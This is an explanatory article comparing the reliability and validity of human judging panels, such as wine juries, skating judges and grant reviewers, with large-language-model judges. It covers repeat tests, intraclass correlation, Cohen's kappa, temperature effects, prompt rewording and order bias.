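# What expert judging panels show about the reliability and validity of AI judges

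## How judging panels and AI judges work and how they are tested

A judging panel is a group of people who score the same items separately. An organizer then combines their scores into one result. Panels rate things that no instrument can measure, such as the quality of a wine, the execution of a jump or the promise of a research proposal. An AI judge is an AI model that scores or compares items in a similar way. It is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, and most of what it scores is text from other AI models. Researchers have tested human panels for decades by giving judges the same item twice, or by giving the same items to two sets of judges. AI judges came into wide use only around 2023, but the same tests work on them, with some important differences.

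### How four kinds of panel reach a result

The International Organisation of Vine and Wine sets out a standard procedure in its guidelines for international wine competitions (OIV, 2025). At least five jurors, and preferably seven, taste each sample in silence from a disguised bottle. They taste one wine at a time and normally no more than 45 a day. For a still wine, each juror marks eleven features on a sheet, and the total can range only from 56 to 100. The wine's score is the average of the jurors' totals, and the guidelines recommend leaving out any total more than seven points from that average. A silver medal requires 85 points, gold 89 and grand gold 93, but no more than 30% of entries may receive medals.

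Figure skating splits judging between two groups. A technical panel identifies each jump, spin and step sequence, each of which has a published base value. Up to nine judges, who can see who is skating, then grade the execution of each element from −5 to +5 and mark the whole program for composition, presentation and skating skills. Under International Skating Union (ISU) rules, the highest and lowest marks for each element are dropped and the rest are averaged.

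Members of grant panels discuss applications before they vote. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a few assigned reviewers score each application first, and NIH uses those scores to set weak applications aside before the full panel discusses the rest. According to NIAID's *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, every member then votes privately in whole numbers from 1 (best) to 9, and NIH multiplies the average by ten. The members can see the assigned reviewers' scores before they vote, so their votes are less independent than the wine jurors' marks. According to NIH's (2025) training for reviewers, an advisory council then does a second review. Cobb (2026), in *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes*, describes an August 2026 proposal under which NIH would calculate the score internally and release only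 one of three categories.

Computer science conferences decide which papers to accept by judgment rather than by formula. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, hides the identities of authors and reviewers from each other, and NeurIPS (2026) warns in its handbook that it will reject papers that break this rule. Under the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS (2026), reviewers submit their reviews, and an area chair (a senior academic who oversees a batch of papers) writes a first summary. The authors then reply, a discussion follows, and the area chair writes a final summary, called the meta-review. ACL Rolling Review, which serves conferences on language technology, requires three reviews and one meta-review for each paper (*ARR Area Chair Guidelines*, 2024). In *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the NeurIPS organizers tell area chairs that their judgment about how to synthesize the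 reviews "largely determines our program".

### What an AI judge does

A developer gives an AI judge a prompt containing instructions, the item to be judged and usually some criteria, and the model generates a verdict, often with a justification. In pointwise judging, the model scores a single item, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In rubric grading, the model answers a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer names the right drug or warns about the dose, and software adds up the yeses. Language models generate text partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, which is lowest at 0.

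Developers of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, use AI judges where a question has no single right answer. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to score qualities such as faithfulness and factual correctness. AI judges are also used in training, where the judge scores a model's answers and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Errors by the judge are worse in training than in a ranking because they carry over into the trained model's behavior.

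AI has been used more cautiously in scientific reviewing. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added one AI-written review to the two human reviews each paper received in the first phase. The AI review in this pilot gave no rating or recommendation, and people made every decision, so the AI was not a judge in the full sense.

### Three separate questions

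Repeatability is how closely one judge's scores match when the judge scores the same item more than once. Agreement is how closely different judges' scores of the same item match. Reliability covers both, and is the share of the differences between scores that comes from the items rather than from error. Validity is how closely the scores track the quality they are supposed to measure.

Researchers can study repeatability and agreement from scores alone, but to test validity they need an outside measure of quality, which is often unavailable. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, note that grant review has no accepted gold standard, which is one reason so much research on it looks at agreement instead. Researchers also define the terms differently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats validity as one of four components of reliability,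 whereas the older usage from psychology keeps the two separate.

There is good reason to measure reliability and validity separately, because a judge can be consistently biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges for bias and most of them for repeatability as well. The most repeatable was Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, which scored 0.992 out of 1 on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers with verdicts from human experts. It also had the worst position bias, the tendency to pick an answer because of its place in the pair. When the researchers showed every pair in both orders, its rate of choosing the first answer was 19 percentage points away from the unbiased 50%. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Agreement between judges doesn't guarantee validity either, since two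 judges can agree because both favor long answers.

### The parts of a score

A simple model from measurement theory breaks any single score into five parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{average} + \text{item} + \text{judge} + \text{judge-by-item} + \text{occasion error}$$

Suppose the wines in a competition average 84 points, and one of them, an oaky white, is 4 points better than average. The juror who tastes it generally scores wines 3 points low but likes oaky whites, which adds 2 points. That morning, after a run of strong samples, the juror also scores 1 point lower than usual. The score is 84 + 4 − 3 + 2 − 1 = 86, whereas a typical juror on a typical day would have given 88.

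In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein named these three kinds of unwanted variation. Level noise is variation in how harsh or lenient judges are overall (the judge term). Pattern noise is variation in judges' personal reactions to particular items (the judge-by-item term). Occasion noise is variation in one judge's scores from one moment to the next. The book counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, because you can't distinguish a judge's lasting reaction to an item from a temporary one if the judge scores each item only once.

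The three kinds of noise harm results in different ways. Level noise cannot change a ranking if every judge scores every item, because a harsh judge lowers all the scores equally. It matters a great deal when different items go to different judges, as in grant and conference review.

The item term is the average score that all possible judges would give the item, which may differ from the item's true quality. If every juror overrates sweet wine, the item term includes that error, and comparing jurors with one another will not reveal it.

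*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies a closely related model to AI judges that choose between two answers. It splits the log-odds of a verdict (a probability on a stretched scale) into the preference that belongs to the item, each judge's general lean, the effect of changes in presentation, and a remainder. To check one judge, the method estimates the item's part from the other judges only. Each judge is therefore compared with a consensus of AI judges, which has the same problem as with sweet wine.

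### Measuring reliability: the intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that is due to differences between the items. Variance measures how spread out the scores are and is the square of the standard deviation.

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{item variance}}{\text{item variance} + \text{error variance}}$$

If the true differences between wines have a standard deviation of 3 points and the error has a standard deviation of 4, the variances are 9 and 16, and the ICC is 9 / (9 + 16) = 0.36. About a third of the variance in scores comes from differences between the wines. Erosheva and colleagues found nearly the same ICC for single reviewers on real grant panels, 0.34 across 2,076 NIH applications and 0.37 across 72 applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Averaging three reviewers raised these to 0.61 and 0.64. Their model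 has only an item term and an error term, so reviewers' harshness, personal taste and passing mood all count as error.

An ICC depends on the items being judged as much as on the judges. If the same jurors taste only fine wines, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the ICC falls to 1 / (1 + 16) = 0.06. This explains why an earlier study of 25 NIH applications, all of which had won funding, found zero agreement, which other writers took as proof that peer review is arbitrary. When Erosheva and colleagues restricted their own data to roughly the best 70% of applications or fewer, their estimate also fell to zero. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a similar problem in rubric grading. In its example, a reliability coefficient of 0.52 seems to describe an AI judge, but a scorer who made no errors would get the same coefficient on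 the same responses.

Reliability figures also depend on what a study counts as error. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score the same answers 50 times each and reported ICCs of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Comparing these with the 0.34 for a grant reviewer is unfair to the reviewers, because the AI figures include only one model's variation from run to run, while the grant figure also includes differences of opinion between experts. Even so, error made up 23% to 42% of the variance in the models' scores, so a difference between an 8 and a 9 on a single run is weak evidence of which answer is better.

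### Measuring agreement: Cohen's kappa

Verdicts such as pass or fail call for another statistic, because two judges will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. For example, suppose judge A passes 90 of 100 answers and judge B passes 75. Both pass the same 75 and fail the same 10, so they agree on 85%. Two judges who passed answers at random at these rates would both pass 0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5% of the answers and both fail 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5%, an agreement of 70%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5, which means the judges achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. If each judge had passed half of the answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% agreement would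 have given a kappa of 0.7.

Norman and colleagues report a drop of this size on MT-Bench, where judges that matched the human verdict about 85% of the time had kappas near 0.48. Chance probably explains only part of the drop, because at the one-third chance rate they give, 85% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.78. Their agreement rate excludes comparisons that people called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them, so the two figures seem to describe different sets of items. On RewardBench, a benchmark where each pair has one preferred answer and ties don't occur, the two figures are much closer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the labels 95.6% of the time and had a kappa of 0.90.

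### Why unreliable scores cannot be very valid

Researchers usually check validity by correlating scores with some other measure of quality. Error in either one weakens the correlation. Random error adds to the spread of the scores, but it has no connection with anything in the other measure, so the two can share only the part of their variance that is not error. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of the effect in 1904:

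$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Since a true correlation cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose an AI judge has a reliability of 0.5 and its reference panel of humans has a reliability of 0.8. Even if the judge and the panel respond to exactly the same quality, their scores will correlate at no more than 0.63, the square root of 0.5 × 0.8. An observed correlation of 0.50 would therefore imply a true correlation of about 0.79 (0.50 / 0.63). Scores from a single NIH reviewer, which have a reliability of 0.34, could not correlate above 0.58 even with a perfect measure of a project's merit.

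*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) first tests whether an AI judge is a stable instrument, with 0.7 as the acceptable minimum, and only then compares the judge with people.

The ceiling holds only if the AI judge's errors are independent of the human panel's. If both reward a confident tone, the shared error raises their correlation, possibly past the ceiling, and makes the judge look more valid than it is. High reliability makes validity possible but doesn't guarantee it. The Qwen judge, for example, is repeatable but biased.

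### Why identical items make the cleanest test

Testers can measure judging error without knowing how good the items are, by comparing scores given to the same item. If a judge gives the same wine 86 and then 90, the whole gap comes from the judging, whereas a gap between two different wines could also reflect the wines. In the score model, two scores from one judge for one item have the same average, item, judge and judge-by-item terms, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the difference between two occasion errors. If such differences have a standard deviation of 4 points, the occasion error in a single score has a standard deviation of 4 / √2, or about 2.8 points. When two judges score the same item, or two panels score the same set of items, the item term still cancels, but the difference now includes the judge and judge-by-item terms as well.

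The items must be identical, since two bottles of the same wine can differ, and the judge must not know they are identical. Testers therefore use a blind duplicate, an item presented a second time without telling the judge, as in a well-known experiment at the California State Fair wine competition. This is easy with an AI judge because a model normally keeps no memory between calls. Testers must turn off caching, as Norman and colleagues did, because it would return a stored copy of the first verdict. Even then, many AI judges repeat their verdicts almost automatically at temperature 0, so testers also change details that should not matter, such as which of two answers comes first.

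## One judge scoring the same item twice

### The California State Fair experiment

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, analyzed blind repeat tastings at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year, in panels of four. Each panel tasted 30 wines in one sitting, with three glasses from the same bottle hidden among them. Judges scored each wine independently before discussing it, and Hodgson used only those first scores. A different bottle, a different day or the influence of other panelists therefore can't explain any difference between a judge's scores for the three glasses.

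About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal band. Another 10% occasionally gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Across all the judges, the pooled standard deviation of scores for the same wine was 3.6 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, two scores from one judge for one wine will differ by more than 3.4 points half the time. The highest and lowest of three scores will be about 6 points apart on average, compared with the 4 points that separate a silver medal from a gold on the OIV's scale.

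Judge J1 on panel Q had a pooled standard deviation of about 4.7 points. Scores of 85, 87 and 94 for one bottle, for example, would produce that figure, and under the OIV's thresholds they would earn it two silvers and a grand gold. The average of these scores is 88.7, and they differ from it by −3.7, −1.7 and +5.3. The squares of these deviations add up to 44.7, and dividing by 2 (one less than the number of scores) and taking the square root gives 4.7. The pooled figure for several wines is the square root of the average of their squared standard deviations.

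Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than wines they liked. Some of that difference may come from the scale, if judges tend to give every rejected wine about the same low score.

Judges who repeated their scores closely one year were no more likely to do so the next (the correlation between years was −0.01), so one year's duplicates are a poor basis for accrediting judges. Even if all judges were equally erratic, a few would stay within one medal band by luck, and the correlation suggests that luck accounts for much of the consistent 10%. Real differences between judges could still be hidden in the noise, because a standard deviation from a single set of three scores is typically off by about half its value, and pooling a few sets only partly fixes that.

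Hodgson also ran an analysis of variance on 65 panels. This method checks whether the differences between wines, and between judges, are larger than the variation within the triplicates alone would produce. The wine alone explained the scores in only about half of the panels. In the others, either the judge had a detectable effect on the scores or the wine had none.

Wine judges do better than chance. Bodington (2017), in *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates*, examined four tastings that included duplicate wines. About a third of judges ranked the duplicates within one rank of a perfect match, and two-thirds within two ranks. The result depended on the judges, how the organizers ran the tasting and how much the duplicate differed from the other wines. Most wine research treats a rating as fixed, but Bodington concludes that researchers should treat it as one draw from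 a range of ratings the judge might have given.

Robert Ashton's 2012 review, *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, found that wine judges were less consistent with themselves than experts in other fields, including medicine and auditing. Part of that gap may come from the items, since it's easier to score a sick patient and a healthy one consistently than two Chardonnays of similar quality.

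### Fingerprint examiners and grant reviewers

Fingerprint examiners compare a print from a crime scene with one from a known person and decide whether the two came from the same finger or different fingers, or call the comparison inconclusive. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners about seven months after an earlier test. Each examiner compared 25 pairs of prints from the earlier test again, without knowing they were repeats. The examiners repeated about 90% of their "same finger" conclusions and about 90% of their "different fingers" conclusions. Most of the answers that changed became "inconclusive" rather than the opposite conclusion.

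Agreement of 90% is easier to reach with three possible answers than on a 100-point scale, and it is an average across easy and hard pairs. Examiners repeated 92% of their same-finger conclusions on pairs they had rated medium or easier, but only 69% on pairs they had rated difficult.

Examiners were almost as consistent after seven months as after a few days. Before comparing two prints, they decide whether the crime-scene print is clear enough to identify anyone. When they saw the same print twice within days, they repeated this decision 92.2% of the time, and after seven months they repeated it 89.7% of the time. Most of the inconsistency was therefore present within days, and it was concentrated on prints that other examiners also disagreed about. An examiner who has to answer yes or no about a borderline print can easily give a different answer the second time.

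In the same data, examiners had wrongly concluded in 226 comparisons that two prints came from different fingers. At the retest, they corrected or withdrew 70% of these errors. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have caught 81%. The difference arises largely because some examiners make this error much more often than others, and so are more likely to repeat it.

Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, found no earlier retest of grant reviewers, so they ran one. In their study, 83 experienced reviewers each scored two short NIH-style summaries of other reviewers' opinions, not whole applications, then scored them again two weeks later. All reviewers got the same summary of an outstanding proposal, plus one of a proposal with a risky approach, a risky investigator or both. In the second round, they chose from words such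 as "outstanding" without seeing the numbers, which made it harder to copy a remembered score.

The retest ICC for the overall score was 0.61 for the outstanding proposal, 0.53 for the one with a risky investigator, 0.00 for the one with a risky approach and 0.62 for the one with both problems. Schmaling and Gallo calculated a separate ICC for each proposal across the reviewers who had scored it, so these figures reflect lasting differences between reviewers. They aren't comparable with the ICC of 0.34 for single NIH reviewers, which reflects differences between proposals. A high retest ICC means that the reviewers who were harsh the first time were harsh again the second time. If all the reviewers shared the same opinion of a proposal and each strayed from it at random by half a point, every retest would be close to the first score, but the ICC would be zero.

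For the same reason, these ICCs can't be set beside Hodgson's 3.6 points. A rough conversion gets closer to what Hodgson measured. In the first round, which had 605 reviewers, the overall scores for the outstanding proposal had a standard deviation of 0.93 points. If 61% of that variance was lasting, the error in one score has a standard deviation of

$$0.93 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.61} = 0.58$$

points on the nine-point scale. The same calculation gives 0.69 points for the risky investigator, 0.83 for both problems and 1.35 for the risky approach. Only 26 to 30 people retested each of the weaker texts, so the last figure could be far off. The direction fits Schmaling and Gallo's own conclusion that reviewers are less consistent about flawed proposals, and it is the opposite of what Hodgson found for wine.

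### How often an AI judge changes its verdict

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Abel Yagubyan gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 29 tasks with two answers each. The tasks came from ten categories, including writing, coding and ethics. Each model compared the two answers 50 times, with the option of a tie, and also scored each answer by itself 50 times. The temperature was 1, the default setting. Yagubyan summarizes the comparisons with the flip rate, the share of runs that went against the most common verdict:

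$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{runs with the most common verdict}}{\text{all runs}}$$

If a judge picks answer A in 40 runs, picks B in 8 and calls a tie in 2, the flip rate is 1 − 40/50 = 20%.

The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but few tasks were near the mean. The rate averaged 2.9% on 14 tasks and 23.6% on the other 15. Verdicts hardly ever flipped on knowledge questions and role-play, but often did on coding, writing and reasoning. As with the fingerprints, most of the inconsistency came from a minority of close cases. The highest rate was 56%, on a reasoning task. A rate can exceed 50% because there were three possible verdicts, so the most common one can occur in less than half of the runs.

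Yagubyan describes the mean flip rate as the share of verdicts that would change on a second run. The true share is higher, because either run can differ from the judge's majority verdict. A judge that splits its verdicts on an item 70 to 30 has a flip rate of 30%, but two of its runs will disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. This formula, applied to the flip rates that Yagubyan lists for each task, implies that two runs disagree at least 18% of the time.

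Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict helps, but the gains shrink quickly. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. It took 3 runs to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. On the 15 unstable tasks, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. Simple probability explains why. If a judge prefers answer A in 60% of runs, the majority of 11 runs will favor A only about 75% of the time, and it would take around 65 runs to reach 95%. When a comparison is that close, it probably doesn't matter much which answer wins.

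The separate scores were much less decisive than the comparisons. The average scores of the two answers to a task differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, while a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. Yagubyan concludes that comparing answers makes judges declare winners where no real difference exists. That may be right for some tasks, but the differences could also be real. Both answers averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room to score one higher than the other, and a judge that sees two answers side by side may notice differences that a whole-number score hides. The judges were also free to call a tie instead of picking a winner.

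The experiment tested only two small models from one company, so its flip rates may not hold for other models. Yagubyan chose pairs of strong, closely matched answers as a stress test, so flip rates should be lower when one answer is plainly worse. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, so some of the flips may come from position bias rather than chance.

### Repeat tests on newer models

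Larger and newer models usually give more consistent scores when they judge the same item twice. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of how AI judges check whether documents are up to date, the researchers sent the same prompts again to replace an earlier batch of verdicts. Out of 1,152 item scores per judge, 7 changed for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That is about 1% or less, but the researchers may not have sent every item again, in which case the true rate is somewhat higher.

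The remaining inconsistency matters less when scores are averaged over many items than when they are used individually. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists of facts, used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B as its judge, at a temperature of 0.7. In five rounds of scoring, 86% to 90% of the 9,045 items got the same score every time. The overall scores of the models under test moved by less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, because random errors on thousands of items cancel out.

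Picking a single winner from a few similar candidates is a harder test of a judge's consistency. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) concerns a system that repeatedly tries to transcribe a table, with an AI judge scoring each attempt. For each of 39 tables, the judge scored the same eight attempts three times. All three scores matched for 69% of the attempts, but the same attempts scored highest in all three rounds for only 41% of the tables. A developer who kept the highest-scoring attempt would often have kept a different one on another run.

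Newer models are also less repeatable, on average, when the material is harder. Norman and colleagues ran their repeat tests at temperature 0 and found that the average repeatability of 16 judges fell from 0.943 on MT-Bench to 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark that includes mathematics and coding. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.98 on both. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three leading models grade 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam three times each, also at temperature 0. On Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic on which 1 is perfect, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877.

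### Why a repeat at temperature 0 is not a second opinion

An AI judge can give the same item different verdicts even at temperature 0. Yagubyan's two judges had flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9% at that setting, and on one task the rate reached 50%. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating the probability of every possible token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. But the hardware rounds numbers slightly differently from run to run, according to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may then change too.

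The more important problem with temperature 0 is that it hides the model's uncertainty. Suppose a judge's verdict depends on one token, and the model gives "A" a 55% probability and "B" a 45% probability. At temperature 1, a hundred runs would split roughly 55 to 45, showing that the call was close. At temperature 0, the judge would answer "A" nearly every time and look certain. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) warn in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* that a fixed setting makes a judge more consistent, but its single verdict can still be misleading.

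When a wine juror tastes the same wine again, their palate has changed and they have just tasted different wines, so the occasion error is new each time. An AI judge at temperature 0 receives the same text and does almost the same calculation, so the exact wording of the prompt affects both verdicts in the same way. A hundred such repeats contain hardly more information than one.

Repeated scores at a higher temperature do add information, but only about one source of error, which is often small. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges score 977 Brazilian student essays three times each at a temperature of 0.7. Variation between repeats accounted for only 7.8% of the variance in scores, compared with 16.7% for differences in how harsh the judges were and 14.3% for judges' reactions to particular essays. Averaging three repeats would reduce the 7.8% to 2.6% and leave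 the rest unchanged. Depending on the judge, the temperature setting caused between 38% and all of the variation between repeats, so a developer could remove much of it by lowering the temperature, but this wouldn't make the scores more accurate.

Rewording the prompt better imitates asking on another day, because it changes something that shouldn't matter and lets the judge start afresh. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 AI judges on 880 items. Each judge saw an item four times, twice with one wording of the instructions and twice with another. For instance, one wording asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other asked whether it was "accurate". The difference between a judge's agreement with itself under the same wording and its agreement across the two wordings shows how much inconsistency the rewording added.

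Rewording lowered agreement most when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, by 18 percentage points on average. It lowered agreement by 6 points on factual questions, and by 3 to 5 points when judges chose the better of two answers or the more relevant of two passages. These averages leave out judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time on that task. After accounting for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that only the effects on coherence and factual questions were clearly large enough to matter. The table gives the coherence results for six judges.

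| AI judge | Same rating, same wording | Same rating, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Medium | 98% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 74% |
| Kimi K3 | 90% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90% | 84% |

Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, would have scored perfectly on any ordinary repeat test, but a third of its ratings changed when the wording of the instructions changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its ratings less exactly but was much less sensitive to wording. A developer who chose between them on repeatability alone would have picked Llama, the model more sensitive to wording.

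Rewording an AI judge's instructions is an imperfect substitute for having a person score the same item again on another day. Two instructions that look equivalent may differ slightly in meaning, and Bellibatlu and colleagues didn't have independent raters check their pairs, so some of the rating changes could be reasonable. Yagubyan's test has a clearer flaw because the second prompt, which changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, added an instruction to think step by step. Rewording also can't expose a bias that the judge shows under every wording, such as a preference for long answers.

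### Using repeats in practice

Organizers of human panels can copy Hodgson's design with little extra work by hiding a few duplicates in an ordinary session, recording the scores before any discussion and publishing the typical error in points on the scale. They can then use that error to identify doubtful results. With an error of 3.6 points, a wine that one judge puts 2 points above the gold-medal cutoff could easily have fallen below it, so it makes sense to use any extra tastings for wines near a medal cutoff. Averaging two independent tastings by the same judge would reduce the error to about 2.5 points, but Ulery and colleagues' results suggest that a different judge is the better choice for the second tasting.

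Norman and colleagues recommend running an AI judge at least three times at temperature 0 and checking for position bias. Yagubyan recommends at least ten runs at temperature 0, but the estimate of how many runs are needed comes from runs at temperature 1. Ten runs at temperature 0 would give nearly identical results, so the repeats would add little. The same ten calls would reveal more if they used five wordings of the prompt, each with the two answers in both orders.

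It also helps to use more runs on comparisons where the verdicts split. Yagubyan suggests starting with 5 to 10 runs for each comparison and using 20 to 50 for those that split. If the verdicts are still split, the developer can report a tie, which is more accurate than naming a winner that the next run might reverse.

The test items should be as hard to tell apart as those the judge will compare in use. A judge that almost never changes its verdict when comparing good answers with bad ones may change it often when comparing two leading models. Developers who use a judge to choose the best of several versions should repeat the whole selection and count how often the winner changes. In the table-transcription study, the scores looked far steadier than the choices based on them.

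## The order in which items are judged

The order in which judges see items can change the scores. An item may gain or lose from its place in the whole sequence, for example by coming last. The item just before it may also pull its score up or down. When a judge compares two items side by side, the one in the first position may have an advantage regardless of quality. In the score model, these effects count as occasion error, but they are harder to remove than ordinary random error. If nine judges watch the same skaters in the same order, the order may push all nine in the same direction, and averaging their marks won't remove that shared error.

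### Identical wines in different places

In the cleanest experiment, reported in *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) told 142 students and local residents in Ontario that they would taste several wines. Each person actually got two, three, four or five samples of a single wine, with about 25 seconds for each, and named one favorite at the end. Because the samples were identical, each position should have been chosen equally often if order had no effect. Instead, about 70% of the people who tasted two samples preferred the first, and the first was also chosen more often than the second and third in every longer sequence. In sequences of four and five, the last sample did well too, but only among the half of the tasters who knew more about wine.

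Mantonakis and colleagues explain both results with one process. The taster compares each new wine with the current favorite, and the favorite wins 70% of the time even though the wines are identical. With four wines, the first must win three comparisons, so its chance of being chosen is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%. The second must beat the first and then win two more comparisons (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 15%). The third must beat the favorite and then win one more (0.3 × 0.7 = 21%), and the last only has to beat the favorite (30%). Less knowledgeable tasters probably stop comparing after a while, so the last wine loses its chance.

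This procedure can favor the last position even when the judges are unbiased. If four wines were identical and every comparison were a fair coin toss, the last wine would win half the time and the first only one time in eight.

The groups were small (13 to 21 knowledgeable tasters for each sequence length), and none of the tasters were competition judges. Studies of other tastings disagree about which position is best. *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) found that the judges of *The Great British Bake Off* favor the first dish they taste in the show's blind round. *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky when tasting options* (Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues, 2018) found a preference for the last whisky at real tastings, even after accounting for the tendency of stronger whiskies to come later. An organizer therefore can't correct for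 order by subtracting a standard bonus from one position.

### Later performers usually score higher

When judges score a contest, later performers usually do better. Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, found that ratings in the Eurovision Song Contest were higher for acts that performed later, whether juries scored all the songs at the end of the show or each one right after hearing it. Scores at the World and European figure skating championships showed the same pattern. A larger follow-up in 2006 examined skating's first round, where the starting order is random. Skaters who started late in that round did better in both that round and the next. The leaders after the first round skate last in the second, so a late start in the first round can lead to another in the second.

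Dean, in *Important Eurovision research*, quotes a newspaper summary of the Eurovision results from 1957 to 2003, in which the act that performed last had a 13% chance of winning and the first had 6%. Over 47 contests, that is about six wins against three, a gap that luck could easily produce, so full rankings give better evidence than wins alone.

*Order effects in the results of song contests* (Antipov and Pokryshevskaya, 2017) analyzed 576 results from New Wave, an international contest for young pop singers. A draw decides the singing order, and 10 to 15 judges hold up their scores right after each song. On a scale where last place is 0 and first place is 100, singing last instead of first was worth about 19 points, or nearly three places with around 16 singers a day. The advantage was about as large on the second and third days, when the judges already knew the singers. Order explained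 only 3.5% of the variance in ranks, so it matters mostly between singers who are closely matched.

The results for Eurovision were weaker. Across 101 entries from 2009 to 2012, the correlation between performing later and ranking better was 0.21 for television viewers and 0.14 for professional juries, and the jury correlation could be due to chance. Later contests can't resolve whether running order affects rank, because since 2013 the producers have chosen the order to make a better show.

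### What a random draw makes possible

Organizers and coaches often put the strongest performers last. *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) reports that gymnastics coaches do this because they know that late performers score higher. Scores would then rise during a competition even if the judges were unbiased, so researchers can't tell from the scores alone how much of the rise is bias. This order also gives the advantage of a late position to the athletes who need it least, as Slate (2012) noted of the American gymnast Jordyn Wieber. A random draw doesn't remove the bias, but it gives all entrants the same chance of a favorable position and lets researchers measure how much position affects scores.

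The Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Belgium draws its playing order before the first round and keeps it through the final, when twelve pianists play over six evenings. Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, found that a finalist's rank depended on which evening they played. Ginsburgh and Weyers (2013), in *Nominees, winners, and losers*, reprint the counts for the eleven contests from 1952 to 1991. Of the 22 pianists who played on the first evening, 4 finished in the top four, compared with 11 of the 22 who played on the fifth. The share finishing in the top four was 24% over the first three evenings and 42% over the last three. The effect was much weaker in the violin contest.

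A likely cause is the compulsory concerto, which a composer writes for the occasion. The jurors have never heard it, and they may judge less severely as they get used to it. That would also explain why the second pianist of an evening tends to do better than the first.

Highly ranked finalists go on to have better careers, but perhaps only because they are better pianists. To test whether rank itself affects careers, Ginsburgh and van Ours (2002), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used the draw for playing order as an instrumental variable. They predicted each pianist's rank from something unrelated to talent, such as playing first, then tested whether the predicted rank was associated with later success. If pianists who ranked low because of a bad draw also had weaker careers, the ranking must have made a difference.

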